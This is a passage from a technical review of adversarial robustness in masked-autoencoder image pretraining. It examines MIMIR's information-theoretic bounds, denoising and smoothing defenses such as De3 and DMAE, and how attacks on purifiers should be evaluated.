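Because $r$ includes the true hidden pixels, the perturbation contains clues to what the network has to predict. With 49 visible patches, these clues consist of up to 37,632 plus or minus signs. A network that learns to use them can reconstruct attacked images better than clean ones. A similar problem, called label leaking, is known in one-step adversarial training of classifiers, where perturbations reveal the correct class. The attack on features avoids the problem because it uses only the visible patches.

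MIMIR and adversarial BERT pretraining both attack the reconstruction error, so their perturbations contain the same clues. Xu and colleagues intend the encoder to discard the perturbation and keep the image, but if the encoders learn to use these clues, they do the opposite. Comparing the reconstruction error on clean and attacked images late in pretraining would show whether this happens, and would take only a few minutes on a trained model.

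## Theoretical arguments for robust reconstruction

There are two main theoretical arguments that a network trained to reconstruct clean images should resist attacks. Xu and colleagues argue that its features should contain as little information as possible about the attacked image, so MIMIR penalizes that information. The other argument is that reconstruction makes features insensitive to whatever corrupts the input. Both include valid steps, but neither shows that the final classifier is robust.

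### Mutual information and the information bottleneck

Entropy measures uncertainty, usually in bits. A label with ten equally likely values has an entropy of log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y)=H(X)-H(X\mid Y).$$

Here $H(X)$ is the entropy of $X$, and $H(X\mid Y)$ is the entropy that remains once $Y$ is known. The mutual information is zero when $X$ and $Y$ are independent.

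The information bottleneck is a training objective that minimizes

$$I(x;z)-\beta\, I(y;z),$$

where $x$ is the input, $y$ the label and $z$ the network's features. The features should keep what predicts the label and lose everything else about the input, and $\beta$ sets the balance. An adversarial perturbation seems like something they would lose, since it has nothing to do with what the image shows. MIMIR has no labels during pretraining, so its reconstruction loss takes the place of the second term.

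Classifiers trained with an information bottleneck have done poorly under strong attacks, although early studies reported that they could be more robust than adversarially trained ones. *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues, 2021) traced much of this apparent robustness to gradient masking. On MNIST, the bottleneck networks did well under a one-step attack even when the perturbation budget was large enough to turn every image solid gray. No classifier should beat guessing at that budget, so the attack must have been failing. At a smaller budget, PGD with enough random restarts reduced the networks' accuracy to zero. On CIFAR-10, stronger attacks reduced the accuracy of ordinary networks to zero, while the remaining accuracy of bottleneck networks varied between training runs.

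A toy problem from the same study shows that compression does not always select robust features. One input ranges from −10 to 10, and its sign always gives the label. A second ranges from −1 to 1, and its sign matches the label 90% of the time. The first input is enough to determine the label, but the trained bottleneck classifier also used the second, so an attacker could fool it by changing the second input by 1.

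### MIMIR's bounds

Xu and colleagues start with an ordinary classifier $F$, trained on clean images. Let $x+\delta$ be an attacked image and $\hat{x}$ an autoencoder's reconstruction of it. They define $p$ as the probability that $F$ gives the two images different labels. They expect $p$ to be fairly large for a good autoencoder, because the attack fools $F$ and the reconstruction removes the attack.

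The data processing inequality states that processing a quantity can't add information about anything else. The label $F(x+\delta)$ depends only on the attacked image, and $F(\hat{x})$ depends only on $z$, so

$$I\big(F(x+\delta);F(\hat{x})\big)\le I(x+\delta;z).$$

Fano's inequality then limits how uncertain one label can be when the other is known and the two differ with probability $p$. For $k$ classes, this gives the lower bound

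$$H(F(x+\delta))-h(p)-p\log_2(k-1)\;\le\; I(x+\delta;z),$$

where $h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. For an upper bound, Xu and colleagues assume that $F(x+\delta)$ and $\hat{x}$ lose none of the information that $x+\delta$ and $z$ share. They then use the Hellman–Raviv inequality, which relates error to remaining uncertainty, to obtain

$$I(x+\delta;z)\;\lesssim\; H(F(x+\delta))-2p.$$

| Disagreement between the labels ($p$) | Lower bound | Approximate upper bound |
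|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| 25% | 1.72 | 2.82 |
| 50% | 0.74 | 2.32 |
| 90% | 0.00 | 1.52 |
| 100% | 0.15 | 1.32 |

(In bits, for ten equally likely classes.)

Both bounds fall as disagreement rises to 90%. Xu and colleagues conclude that training should reduce $I(x+\delta;z)$.

### Disagreement is not robustness

The lower bound is correct and implies that very low mutual information forces the labels to disagree. If $z$ contains only 0.74 bits about the attacked image, the labels must differ at least half the time. But a useless network can also produce high disagreement. If the encoder gives every image the same features, mutual information is zero, the decoder always produces the same picture, and $F$ always gives that picture the same label. With ten equally likely labels for the attacked images, disagreement is 90%. A robust system needs the label of $\hat{x}$ to be *correct*,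 and $p$ doesn't measure that.

The lower bound also does not constrain $p$ at realistic amounts of information. If the features distinguish all 50,000 of CIFAR-10's training images, they contain at least log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits. The bound never exceeds 3.32 bits, so any value of $p$ satisfies it. Cutting the information from 1,000 bits to 100 would not force the labels to disagree more often.

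The same arithmetic rules out the assumption behind the upper bound. A label from ten classes can share at most 3.32 bits of information with any other variable, so it can't preserve all the information in features that identify thousands of images. The Hellman–Raviv step also has a problem, because the inequality concerns the best possible guess of $F(x+\delta)$ from $\hat{x}$, while $p$ concerns the label that $F$ gives to $\hat{x}$. For example, an attack could always make $F$ mistake dogs for cats, cats for ships and so on, while a decoder restores every image perfectly. The labels would always disagree, so the inequality would require at least 2 bits of remaining uncertainty about $F(x+\delta)$, but there would be none because the restored image reveals which mistake $F$ made.

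Even sound bounds would not apply to the model MIMIR produces, because they concern a fixed classifier applied to reconstructed images, whereas MIMIR discards the decoder and fine-tunes the encoder. It is therefore unsurprising that the model has almost no robustness after ordinary fine-tuning.

### Separating the image from the perturbation

Xu and colleagues also offer a more intuitive argument. If the image and the perturbation are independent, they write, then

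$$I(x+\delta;z)=I(x;z)+I(\delta;z).$$

Learning to reconstruct $x$ keeps the first term on the right high, so lowering the left side should remove information about $\delta$.

Adversarial perturbations aren't independent of the image, because the attack computes them from the gradient of the loss with respect to that image. Xu and colleagues note that independence is a mild assumption for universal perturbations, which an attacker can add to any image. But a single fixed perturbation has zero entropy, so $I(\delta;z)$ is already zero and can't be reduced.

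The equation fails even when independence holds. Let $x$, $\delta$ and a noise term $n$ be independent Gaussian variables with variance 1, and let $z=x+\delta+n$. The mutual information between a Gaussian signal and its noisy sum is half the logarithm of one plus the ratio of signal variance to noise variance. This gives

$$I(x+\delta;z)=\tfrac12\ln 3\approx 0.549,\qquad I(x;z)+I(\delta;z)=2\cdot\tfrac12\ln\tfrac32\approx 0.405$$

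in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. The equation misses 0.144 nats because $z$ reveals more about $\delta$ once $x$ is known. The correct version, which doesn't need independence, is

$$I(x+\delta;z)=I(x;z)+I(\delta;z\mid x).$$

If $x$ and $\delta$ are independent, the last term is at least as large as $I(\delta;z)$, so a weaker form of the argument holds. Reducing the left side while keeping $I(x;z)$ high limits how much information the features contain about the perturbation.

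This repair doesn't help with real attacks. If $x$ completely determines $\delta$, the last term is zero and $I(x+\delta;z)$ equals $I(x;z)$, so reducing $I(x+\delta;z)$ can only remove information about the clean image. MIMIR's attack is close to this case. It starts from a random point, but its step of 10/255 is larger than its budget of 8/255, so the gradient determines whether each color value ends up higher or lower than in the clean image.

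### What the penalty measures

MIMIR doesn't actually penalize mutual information. It penalizes HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, with a weight of 0.00001. HSIC uses a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two items $a$ and $b$:

$$k(a,b)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|a-b\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The width $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. With this kernel, HSIC is zero only if inputs and features are independent, which is also true of mutual information.

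Otherwise mutual information and HSIC can behave very differently. Suppose an encoder multiplies all its features by 0.01. A decoder can undo this, so mutual information doesn't change. But the features are now so close together that a kernel of fixed width gives almost the same value for every pair, and HSIC falls nearly to zero. Scaling the features back up raises HSIC again, so HSIC doesn't obey the data processing inequality that MIMIR's bounds rely on.

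HSIC has some theory of its own. Wang, Jian and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Hilbert-Schmidt Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Robustness*, prove a bound on how much a perturbation changes a binary classifier's output $h$. Simplified, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,|h(x+\delta)-h(x)|\;\le\; C\,r\,\mathrm{HSIC}(x,z)+o(r)\quad\text{for every }\|\delta\|_\infty\le r.$$

The remainder $o(r)$ is negligible only for very small budgets $r$, and the proof assumes that inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, which photographs do not. More importantly, $\delta$ is fixed while the expectation averages over all images, so the theorem covers one perturbation applied to every image, whereas PGD computes a new one for each.

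Their experiments show that low HSIC is not a reliable sign of robustness. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers without adversarial examples, penalizing HSIC between inputs and features and rewarding HSIC between features and labels.

| Training loss | HSIC between input and last features | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 3.45 | 95.32 | 8.57 |
| + input penalty | 0.00 | 10.03 | 10.10 |
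| + label reward | 43.71 | 95.50 | 1.90 |
| + both | 6.07 | 95.35 | 34.85 |

(Accuracy in percent.)

The most robust network has a higher HSIC (Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, a measure of statistical dependence) with its input than the ordinary network does. Penalizing this dependence helps when training also rewards dependence on the labels, but with the penalty alone the network does no better than guessing. When Wang and colleagues added both terms to three kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 0.05 to 1.5 points.

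MIMIR's penalty added a similar 1.3 points under PGD in its CIFAR-10 ablation. Such a gain can show that the penalty is useful, but not that it works by removing information about the perturbation. Xu and colleagues also tried an estimator based on the eigenvalues of kernel matrices, which resembles mutual information more closely than HSIC does. Its best result was only 0.5 points above training without a penalty. If lower mutual information caused the gain, this estimator should work at least as well as HSIC. The differences are small, so this is only weak evidence against the theory.

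Xu and colleagues plot HSIC during pretraining and find that MIMIR lowers it, as the penalty is intended to. However, they compute HSIC between the features and the whole attacked image, not with the perturbation alone. A better test would train a small network to predict the perturbation from the features. If the theory is right, this should be harder with MIMIR's encoder than with one trained on the same attacks without the penalty.

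### Invariance to whatever corrupts the image

The second argument doesn't need information theory. In *Understanding Masked Image Modeling via Learning Occlusion Invariant Feature*, Kong and Zhang start from MAE's loss. Write $x_v$ for the visible part of an image, $x_h$ for the hidden part, $f$ for the encoder and $g$ for the decoder. They assume that the encoder loses almost nothing, so that some other decoder $g'$ could recover the hidden part from its own features, $g'(f(x_h))\approx x_h$. Substituting this into the loss gives

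$$\|g(f(x_v))-x_h\|^2\;\approx\;\|g(f(x_v))-g'(f(x_h))\|^2.$$

The right side compares the features of two views of one image, as contrastive pretraining does. Kong and Zhang conclude that MAE learns features that stay the same when parts of an image are missing.

You et al. apply the same reasoning to an encoder that learns to remove Gaussian noise $n$. Assuming $g'(f(x))\approx x$, they rewrite the loss as a comparison between $g(f(x+n))$ and $g'(f(x))$, and conclude that the features should be invariant to noise.

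The derivation doesn't quite reach that conclusion, because it compares features only after two different decoders have processed them. An encoder that returns its input unchanged satisfies the assumption perfectly, and a powerful enough decoder could then remove the noise and achieve the lowest possible loss. Yet the encoder's features would still change by the full amount of the noise. Low reconstruction error therefore shows that the encoder and decoder together remove the corruption, not that the encoder does so alone.

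*A Theoretical Framework for Masked Pretraining (MPT)* closes this gap by also assuming that the decoder can't stretch or shrink distances between features by more than a limited factor. Low reconstruction loss then implies that features align for pairs of visible views that share the same hidden part. But the guarantee weakens as this factor grows, and a decoder that removes a lot of noise must shrink some distances by a large factor.

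Real encoders probably do much of the reconstruction, since MAE's decoder is comparatively light and SimMIM's is only a linear layer. Kong and Zhang also replaced MAE's reconstruction loss with a contrastive loss that matches the features of the two views directly. After 400 epochs of pretraining, fine-tuned accuracy was 83.1%, compared with 83.2% for MAE. This result supports their account of why masking improves clean accuracy.

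The assumption that the encoder is nearly invertible is harder to accept for small perturbations. An encoder that preserves an image well enough to recover faint texture will probably also preserve an adversarial perturbation of similar strength. To be invariant to the perturbation, the encoder would have to discard it while keeping equally faint details of the clean image.

### From average noise to the worst case

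Even if the argument works and the final classifier is insensitive to Gaussian noise, this gives only a little protection against attacks. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (2018) shows that, for linear classifiers with randomly chosen weights, the random noise needed to change a label is about $\sqrt{d}$ times the distance to the decision boundary, where $d$ is the number of input values. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, 2016) had already shown that nonlinear classifiers also resist random noise if their boundaries don't curve too sharply.

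The denoising encoder of You et al. was pretrained with noise whose standard deviation averages about 75 steps on the 0 to 255 color scale. For a linear classifier to keep its label about 98% of the time under such noise, the image must lie two standard deviations, or 150 steps, from the decision boundary. An attacker who changes each of the image's $d$ color values by $\epsilon$ can move it up to $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$ toward that boundary. With 150,528 values, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388, so a change of only 0.4 steps per value can be enough to reach the boundary. To guarantee robustness at 4/255 in this way, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 776 steps, three times the range from black to white.

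This calculation assumes that the classifier's weights are equally large, which is the worst case for a given distance to the boundary, but actual networks do no better than it suggests. After ordinary fine-tuning, the MAE-style denoising network from You and colleagues kept 0.31% accuracy under PGD at 4/255, compared with 0.25% for MAE, and AutoAttack reduced both to zero. Fine-tuning may have removed some invariance, so the result doesn't show how invariant the pretrained encoder was.

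MIMIR addresses the difference between average and worst case by using adversarial perturbations as the corruption. But the worst case for reconstruction need not be the worst case for classification. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness (almost) without Touching the Pre-Trained Foundation Model?* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves this with an example. Its autoencoder reconstructs clean images perfectly and attacked ones with very little error, yet a classifier that receives the autoencoder's output fails under attack. The classifier is confident at the exact clean images but wrong just beside them, so even a tiny reconstruction error can cause a misclassification.

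They also prove a positive result about features. For features of length 1, let $s$ be the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked versions, and suppose that the classifier's loss changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance in feature space. Then

$$\text{loss under attack}\;\le\;\text{clean loss}+M\sqrt{2-2s}.$$

With $s=0.99$, for instance, the attack adds at most $0.14M$. The result suggests training the encoder directly to keep clean and attacked features close, instead of relying on reconstruction to do this. AEMIM already searches for perturbations that move the features as far as possible, but its loss still measures only reconstruction quality. The guarantee also depends on fine-tuning, which can make $M$ large or change the encoder.

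### Recent theory of masked autoencoders

Newer theory that deals directly with attacks suggests that plain MAE is fragile. Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *AMRM-Pure*, study how a perturbation changes the attention matrices, which determine how strongly each patch draws on the others. They prove a lower bound on the reconstruction error for attacked images:

$$L_{\text{attacked}}\;\ge\;\tfrac12 L_{\text{clean}}+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{mean}\big(c\,\|A_{\text{attacked}}-A_{\text{clean}}\|^2-b\big).$$

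Here $A$ is an attention matrix in the decoder, $b$ and $c$ are constants, and the mean covers all layers and images. An attack that changes attention enough must worsen the reconstruction. In their examples, barely visible perturbations redirect attention to distant, dissimilar patches and visibly degrade MAE's output. This is evidence against the idea that masking makes an autoencoder insensitive to corruption in general. However, the theorem gives only a lower bound on the damage, so it can't guarantee robustness.

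Other recent work explains why masking produces useful features, but doesn't consider attackers. Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*, analyze data in which all coordinates share one hidden signal and each also has its own independent noise. An ordinary linear autoencoder can learn to reproduce the noisiest coordinates, because doing so reduces its error. A masked autoencoder can't reduce its error this way, because the visible coordinates can't predict a masked coordinate's noise. With enough data, it provably recovers part of the shared signal in cases where the ordinary autoencoder recovers none.

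Their model also shows that a network can learn the right feature and still be easy to attack. Suppose that the masked autoencoder recovers the signal's direction perfectly, and that a classifier uses this direction to predict the signal's sign. If signal strength and average noise variance are both 1, a typical signal changes the classifier's score by about 1, regardless of the number of coordinates $d$. Changing every coordinate by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction shifts the score by about $0.8\,\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. If $d$ is the number of color values in a 224 by 224 image, an attacker can cancel a typical signal by changing each coordinate by 0.3% of its typical noise.

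## Noise-based pretraining and reconstruction at test time

After pretraining, researchers normally discard the masked autoencoder's decoder, which turns damaged images back into clean ones. Some groups keep it and run every image through it before classification, hoping to remove any attack. Others pretrain with random noise instead of masks, or with both, so that the network learns to repair damage that covers the whole image. Published scores for such defenses reach 89% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. But defenses that use randomness or several stages are hard to attack properly, and the highest scores were measured with attacks that didn't target the whole defense.

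### Denoising before classification

You and colleagues replace the masks in MAE and SimMIM with Gaussian noise and change almost nothing else. They call this noisy image modeling (NIM). On its own it gives no protection at 4/255, so they add a defense called De3, which uses the pretrained decoder at test time:

$$\hat y = c\big(g(f(x'+\sigma n))\big).$$

Here $x'$ is the incoming image, which may contain an attack, and $n$ is fresh random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The noise level $\sigma$ is measured on the 0 to 255 color scale. The pretrained encoder $f$ and decoder $g$ remove the noise, and a separate classifier $c$ labels the result. The classifier is fine-tuned on lightly noised and denoised images so that it learns to classify the decoder's imperfect output.

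| Pretraining | Step before the classifier | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | none | 83.05 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| MAE | hide 75% of patches and refill them | 44.96 | 11.58 | 2.58 |
| NIM | none | 82.58 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| NIM | De3, noise level 70 | 78.68 | 34.61 | 23.24 |
| NIM | De3, noise level 140 | 70.69 | 39.82 | 33.70 |

(Accuracy of ViT-B networks on ImageNet in percent, with a budget of 4/255.)

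With the stronger noise, De3 is about as robust as the MAE network that the same researchers trained adversarially for 20 epochs. The SimMIM-based version does nearly as well, with 32.46% accuracy under AutoAttack.

Masking an image and refilling it with MAE halves clean accuracy and adds little robustness. Clean accuracy falls because MAE reconstructs images poorly from a quarter of their patches. The average quality of its reconstructions corresponds to an error of roughly 23 color steps per value, compared with 11 for NIM at noise level 70 and 15 at level 140. Robustness improves little because the visible patches still contain part of the perturbation, and the decoder fills the gaps from those patches. The comparison slightly favors NIM, whose classifier was trained on denoised images. But fine-tuning a classifier on refilled images, using an MAE variant that also reconstructs visible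 patches, lowered its accuracy both with and without an attack.

You et al. attribute De3's success to the noise overwhelming the perturbation, since the noise is 140 steps, 35 times the attacker's four. That is true of each color value separately, but an attack adds up across the whole image. An attack that changes every color value by the full four steps has a total length of about 1,550 steps, while the noise moves the image only about 140 steps in the same direction. The perturbation is therefore still detectable in the noisy image, and whether the decoder removes it depends on what the decoder has learned. This may be why AutoAttack still fools the classifier on more than half of the images it would otherwise get right.

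### Adjusting the noise level

An operator can change De3's noise level at any time. Raising it from 70 to 140 lowers clean accuracy by 8 points and increases accuracy under AutoAttack by 10.5 points. Adversarial training fixes the balance between clean and robust accuracy, and changing it requires another training run. You et al. suggest that a self-driving car could use more noise in a hostile environment and less in a safe one, although this assumes that someone can tell the two environments apart.

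The adjustment works only if the decoder can handle different amounts of noise. Networks pretrained with one fixed noise level reconstructed images badly when the noise was stronger or weaker than that level, so turning the noise down could hurt clean accuracy as well as robustness. You et al. therefore draw a new level for each image during pretraining. They prefer a gamma distribution with a mean of 75 and a standard deviation of 15, which did better than the uniform distributions they tried. Levels above 140 occur in only about one in 5,000 images, so the decoder is mostly extrapolating at those levels.

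De3 also makes classification slower. Every image passes through two ViT-B encoders and a decoder instead of one encoder, which more than doubles the computation.

### Randomized smoothing

Noise can also support a mathematical guarantee. Randomized smoothing turns any base classifier $f$ into a smoothed classifier that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the image:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\;\Pr_{\eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big].$$

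Suppose that $f$ gives the correct class for a share $p$ of the noisy copies. An attacker who adds $\delta$ to the image shifts the whole cloud of copies by $\delta$. The shift does the most damage if the base classifier's decision boundary is a flat plane at right angles to $\delta$. The share of correct votes then falls to

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. No other base classifier can lose more votes. The correct class therefore keeps its majority as long as

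$$\|\delta\|_2 < R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma=0.5$ (on a color scale from 0 to 1) and 99% of the votes correct, $R$ is 1.16. Cohen and colleagues proved this result in 2019, in a slightly stronger form that accounts for the runner-up class. The radius $R$ is the image's certificate. Certified accuracy at a radius is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and whose certificates are at least that large.

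Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, apart from a small chance of sampling error, whereas accuracy under AutoAttack is an upper bound. Future attacks therefore can't push the classifier below its certified accuracy. But the guarantee covers only the majority vote over many noisy copies of each image, so the operator has to classify all of those copies. It also holds only for perturbations within a given ℓ2 radius. Changing each of an image's $d$ color values by up to $\epsilon$ can produce a perturbation of ℓ2 length $\epsilon\sqrt d$, so for a 224 by 224 image, a radius of 1.5 covers every attack that changes each value by at most about 0.99/255.

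### Denoising masked autoencoders

*Denoising Masked AutoEncoders Help Robust Classification* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2022) presents a pretraining task designed for smoothed classifiers. The denoising masked autoencoder (DMAE) adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to the whole image, hides 75% of the patches, and learns to reconstruct the clean image. The loss covers visible patches as well as hidden ones, because the visible patches are noisy too. Unlike De3, DMAE discards the decoder after pretraining. Fine-tuning uses noisy images and an extra loss term that penalizes the network for giving different predictions on different noisy copies of the same image.

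| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original randomized smoothing | 49.0 | 37.0 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.0 |
| Diffusion denoiser and BEiT | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| DMAE, ViT-B | 69.6 | 57.9 | 47.8 | 35.4 | 22.5 |
| DMAE, ViT-L | 73.6 | 64.6 | 53.7 | 41.5 | 27.5 |
| *Largest change per color value covered* | *0.33/255* | *0.66/255* | *0.99/255* | *1.31/255* | *1.97/255* |

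(Certified accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images in percent, by ℓ2 radius, using the best noise level for each radius. The last row is the radius divided by $\sqrt d$.)

These numbers are lower than the scores of other defenses, but they are a much stronger result because they hold against every attack within the budget. AutoAttack at 1/255 fooled Huang and colleagues' five classifiers on almost every image. At nearly the same budget, no attack can reduce the accuracy of DMAE's ViT-B on the test images below 47.8%. The tradeoff is that this ViT-B has a clean accuracy of only 73.0%.

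The table combines results from several networks, and an operator would have to choose one. The ViT-L with the best score at radius 0.5 has a clean accuracy of 81.7% but no certificates at radius 1.0 or beyond, while the one with the best score at radius 3.0 has a clean accuracy of 65.7%. These cutoffs exist because the number of votes limits the radius. Wu and colleagues certify each image with 10,000 noisy copies, and even if every copy gets the correct class, this establishes only that $p$ is at least about 0.9993. The radius therefore can't exceed about 3.2 times the noise level. A guarantee at 4/255 would need a radius of 6.1, which none of these networks can reach. They may still resist some attacks at that budget, but the certificates can't show it.

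The effect of DMAE's pretraining task itself is less certain. Wu and colleagues froze the encoders of DMAE and ordinary MAE and trained a linear classifier on each. At a noise level of 0.25, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 45.3% for DMAE and 13.3% for MAE. DMAE also certified 77% of the images it classified correctly at that noise level, against 41% for MAE, so better general accuracy doesn't fully explain its lead. But MAE's frozen encoder had been pretrained without noisy images, so it was bound to do poorly on them. Fine-tuning the whole MAE network on noisy images with DMAE's recipe might close much of the gap, but Wu and colleagues don't report such a run. The recipe clearly matters, since the extra loss term alone raised certified accuracy for ViT-L at radius 1.5 from 45.8% to 53.7%.

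The smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, so one could also certify De3 by repeating its noise step and taking a vote. With 10,000 noisy copies at noise level 140, the certificates could cover perturbations of at most about 1.2/255, so attacks would still be the only evidence for De3's accuracy at 4/255.

### Frequency-domain prompts

Huang and colleagues leave MAE's weights alone and change the image instead, following their hypothesis that MAE is fragile because it relies on medium and high frequencies. They add learned patterns, called prompts, to those frequencies, so that an attacker has less room to work there. First they group the training images into 1,000 clusters by their encoder features. For each cluster they learn one prompt that makes its clean images easier to classify. At test time, the defense works as follows:

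1. Find the cluster whose center is closest to the image's features.
2. Take the Fourier transform of the image, add that cluster's prompt to the medium and high frequencies, and transform back.
3. Classify both the original and the prompted image, and add the two sets of class scores.

No adversarial examples are involved in training the prompts, which makes the results surprising.

| Classifier | Clean | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack |
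|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 83.6 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 0.0 |
| MAE with prompts | 82.7 | 69.3 | 56.8 | 15.9 |
| MAE with prompts, differentiable selection | 82.7 | 53.8 | 68.6 | 14.0 |

(Accuracy on ImageNet in percent. PGD and AutoAttack have a budget of 1/255.)

A defense that keeps 69.3% accuracy under PGD but only 15.9% under AutoAttack is probably masking its gradients. AutoAttack finds adversarial examples that plain PGD misses. Some gap between the two attacks is normal, but here it is 53 points, compared with 5 for the adversarially trained MAE network of You and colleagues.

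The selection step could easily block useful gradients. The choice of the closest cluster is discrete, so a tiny change to the image usually doesn't change which prompt is added. The gradient therefore carries no information about whether a different prompt would help the attacker. The choice may matter a great deal, because images in a cluster look alike and often share a class, so a prompt that helps classify them can act as extra evidence for that class. PGD attacks the image while this evidence stays in place. With a single prompt shared by all images, which requires no selection, accuracy was only 35.2% under PGD and 3.8% under AutoAttack.

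Huang and colleagues tested whether the robustness came from obscured gradients. They replaced the hard choice with Gumbel-softmax, a random but differentiable approximation that lets gradients flow through the selection. Accuracy under PGD was still 53.8%, and accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack rose, so they concluded that the robustness doesn't come from obscured gradients.

The experiment supports a weaker conclusion. Making selection differentiable lowered the defense's score under PGD by 15.5 points, so at least that much of the original score came from the missing gradient. The score rose under Carlini–Wagner, but an attack with access to more of the defense should do at least as well as before, so the new gradients are probably unreliable. Gumbel-softmax also adds its own randomness, which an attack has to average out. Above all, the gap between PGD and AutoAttack is still 40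 points.

The gain under AutoAttack, from zero to about 15%, may be partly real. Accuracy also rose on other datasets at 4/255, from 5.2% to 32.0% on textures and from 0.2% to 23.0% on birds. But AutoAttack wasn't designed for this defense either. An attack that first pushes the image toward the wrong cluster and then toward the wrong class might remove most of the remaining gain.

### Purifiers and attacks that ignore them

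Purification removes a perturbation from an image before an ordinary classifier processes it. De3 is one example, and masked autoencoders have inspired several others. *Adversarial Purification of Information Masking* (2023) describes a purifier that masks patches to destroy the perturbation in them, then reconstructs the patches.

Tsai, Chao and colleagues (2023), in *Test-time Detection and Repair of Adversarial Samples via Masked Autoencoder*, used an unmodified MAE. They observed that its reconstruction error is higher on attacked images than on clean ones, and used this for both detection and repair. Their detector caught 82% of attacked images on average, at a setting that also flagged one in five clean images. To repair an image, they searched for a small change that lowers MAE's reconstruction error, in effect running PGD backwards. For an undefended ResNet-50, this raised accuracy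 under PGD at 8/255 from 0% to 21.3%.

They also tested an attacker who knows about the defense. This attacker tries to fool the classifier while keeping MAE's reconstruction error low, by maximizing

$$L_{\text{class}}(x)-\lambda L_{\text{MAE}}(x).$$

The attack became weaker as $\lambda$ increased, and Tsai and colleagues conclude that fooling both networks at once is difficult. But the attacker doesn't need to fool MAE, only to find an image that the classifier gets wrong after the repair, and this loss never involves the repaired image. Dou and colleagues later tried a similar attack on their own purifier, and their results show that surviving it proves little. At one setting, the defense kept 87% accuracy under this attack, but an attack through the whole defense reduced accuracy to 51% on CIFAR-10.

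Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, train a masked autoencoder as a purifier. During training, it receives attacked images with half of the patches hidden and learns to output the whole clean image. At test time, it receives all the patches. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, the purified images gave 92.30% clean accuracy and 88.73% under AutoAttack, far above any adversarially trained network in their comparison.

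The attack in these tests targeted only the classifier, not the purifier. Chen and Lu acknowledge this and call the setting practical, which is fair if the attacker doesn't know a purifier is in use. But the scores can't be compared with those of adversarially trained networks, which are tested against attackers who know the whole defense. The same table lists 87.29% for DiffPure, a purifier that adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model. In the tests that Dou and colleagues cite, where the attacker also targets the purifier, DiffPure scores 42.20%, even with a larger classifier.

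Oddly, accuracy on CIFAR-100 with Chen and Lu's purifier is higher on attacked images (76.22%) than on clean ones (73.67%). They suggest that the purifier has mainly learned to map attacked images back to clean ones. A simpler explanation may be label leaking, in which each perturbation contains a clue to the true class. A purifier trained on such attacks can learn to use this clue, but an attacker who knew about the purifier would not leave it.

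### Attacking the whole defense

A proper attack on a purifier has to target the purifier and the classifier together as one function, $F(x,n)$, where $n$ is any random noise or masks. This is difficult for two reasons.

The first is randomness. A gradient computed with one draw of the noise shows how to fool the classifier for that draw, but the defense will use a different one. The attacker needs a perturbation that works on average, and can estimate the right direction from $K$ draws:

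$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb E_n\big[L(F(x,n),y)\big]\approx\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x L(F(x,n_k),y).$$

This technique is called expectation over transformation (EOT). If the attack averages over too few draws, its steps largely cancel out and the defense appears more robust than it is. You et al. used a version of AutoAttack that averages over draws in this way, so De3's scores are more credible than most. They also tested an attacker that knew the exact noise in advance. Under PGD at 2/255, raising the noise level then added little robustness. Much of De3's benefit at high noise levels therefore depends on the attacker being unable to predict the noise, and an attack that averages over more draws might remove some of that benefit.

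Random defenses have another weakness that robust accuracy doesn't capture, because it normally counts only one attempt per image. If a defense classifies an attacked image correctly 90% of the time, an attacker who submits the image ten times has a 65% chance of causing at least one error.

The other obstacle is the purifier's depth, since it may run for dozens of steps and storing every intermediate result to compute a gradient can exhaust memory. Some attackers approximate the purifier's gradient, usually by treating the purifier as if it returned the image unchanged. This method, called BPDA, is useful when a step has no gradient, but the approximation can be poor. Attackers can instead store only some of the intermediate results and recompute the others when needed, which is slower but gives the exact gradient.

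### AMRM-Pure

Dou and colleagues tested their purifier, AMRM-Pure, with a demanding attack of this kind: 200 steps of PGD, 20 random draws at each step, and exact gradients. The purifier resembles Tsai and colleagues' repair method. It starts from the incoming image and repeatedly changes it to lower a masked autoencoder's reconstruction error:

$$x^{s}=\mathrm{clip}\big(x^{s-1}-\lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L_{\text{rec}}(x^{s-1}))\big).$$

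With MAE, this takes 150 steps on ImageNet. The aim is to restore the attention patterns that the attack disturbed. The defense doesn't have the clean image's attention patterns to compare against, so it uses reconstruction error as a proxy. Dou and colleagues' theorem gives this some support, since it implies that, up to a constant, low error means little change in attention. It doesn't imply that the classifier will classify the purified image correctly.

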